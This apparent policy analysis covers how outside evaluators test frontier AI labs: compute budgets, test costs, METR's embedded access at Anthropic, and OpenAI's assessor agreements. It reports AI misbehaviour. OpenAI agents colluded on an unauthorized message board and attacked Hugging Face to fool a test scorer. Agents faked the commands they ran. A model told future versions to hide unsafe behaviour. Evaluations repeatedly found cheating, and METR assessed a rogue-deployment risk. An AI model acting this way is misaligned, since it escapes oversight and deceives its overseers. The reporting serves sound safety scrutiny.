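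AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. The last figure looks high, because under that formula a 40-hour task would need only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. But longer tasks do need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

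Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, which offers no such check, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast in security, where larger budgets raised scores on an offensive test but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive one.

A score that is still rising when the evaluator stops the test is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Low token limits also distort comparisons between models, since newer ones tend to gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the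 doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the higher limit and 67 to 91 days with the lower one.

It is hard to know how much compute is enough for a test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in earlier tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds five percentage points, another 20 points will take 16 times as many tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more compute no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. That budget may be very large for the short hacking tasks, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

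### The Erdős problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

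GPT-6 Astra also solved a third problem during that run, at a cost of $405. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of GPT-6 Astra's. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the third solution because it cost more than the $300 limit. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent software. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems for over $220,000 in compute, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Two of the five cost more than $300 and were solved in only one attempt out of three, so a single cheap attempt could easily have missed them. Much of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that the model never solved.

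Epoch compares the $220,000 with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The $20,000 appears to count only the $300 allowed per problem, but the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, which would bring the original run to about $37,000.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI may have used a stronger model as well as more compute. Lean also makes the test harder, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch's score fairly measures what $300 could buy in September, but it is a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with its own compute.

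### The bill for one large test

METR's task suite has 228 tasks. If an evaluator ran a model six times on each task, using 10 million output tokens per run at $20 per million, the 1,368 runs would cost $200 each, or about $274,000 in total. At 100 million tokens per run, the total would be about $2.7 million. METR has used more runs than that, about eight per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

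The table compares these costs with one year's money. METR's figure spreads its recent $71 million in commitments over three years, and Anthropic's figure is its compute commitments for the year ending in September 2027.

| Organisation | One year's money | $274,000 test | $2.7 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | 2.7% | 27% |
| METR | about $24 million | 1.2% | 12% |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $89 million | 0.3% | 3% |
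| Anthropic (compute only) | $70.7 billion | about 2 minutes' worth | about 20 minutes' worth |

Ten of the larger tests a year would cost $27 million, more than METR's annual share and nearly three times CAISI's appropriation.

The actual cost would probably be much lower. Most tokens in a long run are usually text the model rereads at each step, which costs far less than text it writes. In AISI's earlier hacking tests, with a limit of 50 million tokens read and written combined, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, 1,368 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $314,000.

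Most of METR's tasks are also too short to need 100 million output tokens. If the evaluator allowed that many only on the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, those runs would cost $372,000 even at $20 per million tokens. Some evaluators get free tokens from developers, which would reduce the cost further.

But the calculation also omits the cost of the computers on which the agents work, of repeating runs after something breaks, and of having staff read the transcripts. The evaluator may also want to try several kinds of agent software, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold difference in cost between set-ups on identical tasks.

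Time can be a tighter limit than money. One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to an Erdős problem took 84 hours of work, which would use up most of a four-day testing window. An evaluator can run many attempts in parallel if the developer's usage limits allow it, but then the evaluator can't learn from one attempt before starting the next.

### Long tasks and human reference times

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made its estimates more precise, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

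METR has timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the time for the rest. The time horizon of a very capable model therefore depends partly on these estimates. Only 5 of all 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and this shortage of long tasks added to the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The problem already existed in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours and only 14 of METR's tasks fell within that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's score, even by accident, by training on similar work.

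Long tasks are expensive to add mainly because of the labor. Suppose METR wants 20 new tasks of 40 hours each. If one engineer can build and check a task in a month, each would cost about $29,000 to build, at the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee. Having three skilled people attempt each task at $150 an hour would add $18,000. All 20 tasks would cost about $940,000.

The month and the hourly rate are guesses, probably optimistic. If half the people gave up or failed, METR would need twice as many attempts and the total would rise to $1.3 million. If each new task took one engineer five months, as long as Zero Energy took to build, the 20 tasks would cost over $3 million.

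METR could pay for this out of its new funding, but three human attempts at each of 20 tasks would take 2,400 hours of expert work. The tasks may also not stay useful for long, as happened with Zero Energy. Month-long tasks would stay useful for longer, but each human attempt would take a month.

The more reliable a model has to be, the more runs it takes to test it. An evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short. METR's existing tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. More compute would make scores on these tasks more accurate, but it wouldn't make the tasks more realistic.

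### OpenAI's advice on test settings

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, advises outside evaluators to decide what they want to show before choosing the test settings. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the best tools, agent software and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should give the attacker realistic resources, because too large a budget can exaggerate a danger and too small a budget can hide it.

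OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the number of attempts, the tokens, the time and the cost, and to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising. It cites a UK institute test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Where possible, reports should include the expected cost of each success. At $10 per attempt, a model that may look weak because it succeeds only 5% of the time costs $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

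Evaluators with larger budgets still need to check how a model succeeded. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then reduced it to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and found cheating.

This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of compute and staff time. OpenAI offers evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, but does not promise a minimum amount of compute or time. It also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex. This makes them less likely to underestimate a model, but they still depend on OpenAI's knowledge of what works best.

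### Cheaper tests and help from AI

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of runs a test needs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that stops repeating a task once the result is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores. An evaluator that planned only six runs per task would probably save less. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

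Short runs can replace some long ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full test of 107 tasks, with five runs each and up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of nearly 27 billion tokens. The researchers could tell one generation of models from the next with 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. They had much more trouble predicting which new tasks a model could solve. Short runs are therefore good for ranking models but not for finding a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

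AI can do some of the work. Epoch used it to write the Lean versions of 18 of the 68 Erdős statements, and Bloom checked each one. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to end runs in which the model under test kept repeating itself, but warned that its judgement might be less reliable in some subjects than in others. AI can also help read transcripts. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and has released software to help evaluators decide which parts of a transcript to examine closely.

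This help is most valuable where a computer can check the result, as with a Lean proof. An AI system can also draft long tasks and look for mistakes in them, which might cut the month of engineering in the estimate above. It can't replace the people who attempt the tasks to show how long the work takes a human. Developers can use the same methods, with far more compute and with models that evaluators haven't seen. AI assistance may therefore make outside tests much better without narrowing the gap between evaluators and the companies they assess.

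## METR's team inside Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, and since October 2026 six of its staff have had roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. This work isn't tied to a release date, so METR can spend months investigating a question instead of days testing a model. In November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the finding.

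### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first risk report METR reviewed covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic rated that risk as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal review.

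METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

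METR also found that Anthropic's argument had not considered the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and the model's record since release supported that conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Some of that evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR had seen part of it through other work with Anthropic, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

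Anthropic could sometimes also block a review from appearing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three reviewers did not change their conclusions.

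In 2026 METR staff also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in both.

### The pilot with four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of checking the companies' arguments. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was making progress.

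METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It considered what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

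The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without METR disclosing its departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

METR also made compromises in what it wrote. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

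METR stood by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But the compromises made the report less useful to anyone who wanted to know which of the four companies managed its agents worst.

### Negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators, one person said.

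The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR already has a six-level confidentiality policy. The strictest level limits information to certain people within METR. METR could manage a ban that applied only to individuals by sending different people to each company, but a ban on whole organisations would be much worse, because a few developers could tie up most of the experienced evaluators.

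Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in its current talks with evaluators it already knew that they controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This reply does not rule out that Anthropic wanted more control a week earlier. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, though it does redact confidential information.

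In September, Anthropic had already chosen Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

Accenture is a particularly awkward choice because it is also Anthropic's business partner, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic even if the evaluation fee is small. This matters more when the evaluator is judging whether Anthropic manages its risks well, which is hard for outsiders to check, than when it is attacking the model's safeguards, which another evaluator could try to repeat.

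### The October terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access was roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement could be as valuable as the hardware, because an evaluator with access to thousands of documents still needs someone to point out the important ones, and employees may stay silent if they think they could lose their jobs for talking.

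METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Customer data probably matters little for risks inside the company. Privilege could matter more after a serious incident, because lawyers often direct a company's investigation.

The exclusion of model architecture could be a real handicap, because how well a company can monitor a model's reasoning depends partly on how it built the model. METR's team will still have to take Anthropic's word for some of this.

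Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. By objecting, METR would warn readers that something important was missing and make excessive redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

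METR had asked for similar conditions the day before the announcement. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
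| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly | – |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after this review. It was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

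The tiers let a new evaluator earn Anthropic's trust before it sees the most sensitive information. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the first tier has a reason to keep its criticism mild. There is a good case for checking reports in SecureBio's field before publication, because some details could help people make weapons. That justifies removing those details, but it doesn't require a right to block the conclusions.

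### How METR measured the speed of AI progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, three weeks after the new terms. However, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work had begun well before the new programme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

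METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or about 28 weeks of work for one person.

METR's team wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, efficiency and its own use of AI. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics, according to METR's account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

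Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and commenting on the work. Their help probably explains how such a small team covered so much. It also means that METR saw some of the evidence through the company's own analysts.

METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The team compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen by 10 points a year before then and 19 afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

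| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

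METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models may have helped show whether the faster progress has continued. thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make it more likely that progress is still faster than before.

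### Causes and limits of the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that figure is right, then without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Hiring may have caused some of the rest.

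Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though there were signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more. AI was speeding up research well before it could do all of the work, a possibility that METR had in May accused Anthropic of overlooking.

Employees gave much larger estimates of AI's effect. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because doing individual tasks 12 times as fast doesn't necessarily make a company progress 12 times as fast. METR's randomised trial had already shown that such self-reports can be unreliable.

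METR found no evidence that a lack of compute, data or better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

The estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models could also be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate AI's progress at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

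Before the investigation, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration in progress, according to thezvi. Most of the staff who worked on the investigation came to believe that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though some disagreement remained. This suggests that the internal evidence was persuasive, but outsiders can't see enough of it to judge for themselves.

METR published a second report on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's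 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR would have found this very hard to establish without internal access.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

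Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to achieve it, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

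McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable. If a particular research method had doubled Anthropic's speed, a detailed description could help its competitors do the same. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's business while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The redactions are especially harmful because experts outside the two organisations might have read the missing evidence differently. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. thezvi points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, which would help readers judge whether progress will keep accelerating. METR accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

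Anthropic could let more people check the evidence without publishing it, for instance by showing the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

METR may be able to publish more under the October terms, because the categories listed by UA.News don't obviously cover headcount, internal forecasts or the effect of AI on research speed. But Anthropic could again remove much of the same evidence if it interprets "model architecture" broadly enough to include its training methods. METR could then say publicly what kind of material was missing and whether it agreed with the removal, but it couldn't reveal the evidence.

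### How much six people can check

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the arrangement but thought the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but learn little about the rest. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, calling the announcement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

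Anthropic probably has about 500 technical employees for each member of METR's team. How much this gap matters depends on what the team is trying to find out.

A few people can be enough to show that a large company's argument is weak, because one serious flaw can undermine it. In May, METR didn't need to inspect all of Anthropic to see that a survey was too small or that the company had overlooked a danger. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the review.

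A small team can also answer some questions about the company as a whole. For the November assessment, METR could use test scores and spending records that summarised the work of thousands of people. It still depended on Anthropic to measure the right things and record them accurately.

Krell's criticism is strongest when the team needs to find out whether something has gone wrong. Suppose three incident records contain evidence of a serious problem, and METR has time to read a random 5% of all records. It would have about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three. The team should do better than this because it can search the records, use AI to read them and ask employees where to look. But finding nothing would still be much weaker evidence than finding a problem.

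Krell wants Anthropic to embed more evaluators as its models become more capable, but METR would struggle to provide them. The six at Anthropic are already at least 12% of METR's full-time staff. Six at each of the four companies in the pilot would take 24 people, or about half of METR's staff. METR also can't yet share the work at Anthropic, because nobody else has the same access there.

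## OpenAI and its outside assessors

OpenAI negotiates the terms of each outside assessment separately, and those terms largely determine what the evaluators can find out. In August 2026 METR published an inquiry into an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI had chosen the dates the inquiry covered. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors. They can see much that a pre-release test would not show, but they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

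### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test began exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, on contract to METR, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the researchers back twice in August, for a total of six days. They used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which would cost CAISI 4% of its annual appropriation.

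The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It probably had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which gave agents assigned to those programs a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

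The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. It also excluded how the behaviour had developed during training, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Researchers who studied the incident think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If they are right, the causes in training may matter more than the details of the break-in.

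METR's inquiry also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the inquiry can't help settle it.

OpenAI also decided which transcripts the team saw. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the team would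 have seen fewer than a quarter of these.

The larger set let the team check how complete its evidence was. The team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the results, it estimated that it had transcripts of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had.

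The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation of an incident requires full transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. The team got most of the transcripts and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not search the training data or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated that model after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

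Three people also couldn't read over a thousand transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered the other 5% or so of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One agent described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that the code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its secrets to a rival.

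At least 96 of the transcripts were unreliable because agents had made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. All the cases the team found were small tests of the technique, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The team said that, apart from the removals the report pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the team also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions.

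The inquiry provides good evidence of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July. The public would know much less about the attack without it, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders during its own investigation. The inquiry provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI had prepared for such an attack or responded to it, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave those questions out.

### The dismissals

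Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

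Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denies doing so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports.

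OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It gave no more specific reasons. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

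The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't discuss, and the three have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may sincerely believe that Korbak broke its rules by doing something he considered part of his job.

Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak to evaluators, which is understandable if METR's main contact could lose his job without knowing which conversation was the problem. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who works closely with outside safety groups could lose their job next.

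Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations in the November agreements.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. The table combines OpenAI's terms, many of which thezvi quotes, with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in press reports. A dash marks a missing detail.

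| Assessor | Scope | People | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | 6 | 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | – | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
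| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | – | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | – | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

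Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first report will cover the training claim and the second will cover the other three. There is already some reason for concern. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

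If all six people work full time, Apollo will put in about two person-years of work. That is nearly four times as much as METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic, so staff time is unlikely to be the main limit on what Apollo can learn. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information simply because it might look bad.

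METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at tasks and receives a reward for the successful ones. METR can query versions of the model from different stages of the run and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It could do neither in the Hugging Face inquiry, where the main model was unavailable and training was out of scope. METR will set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

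OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second project, which would test OpenAI's monitoring systems more broadly than METR and Redwood did earlier in the autumn. They have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests instead of running a full set of its own on the models. This is a good use of six weeks because a flaw in one test could affect OpenAI's conclusions about several models. The longer project planned for 2027 could be more valuable because it would include information that outsiders rarely see about how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models.

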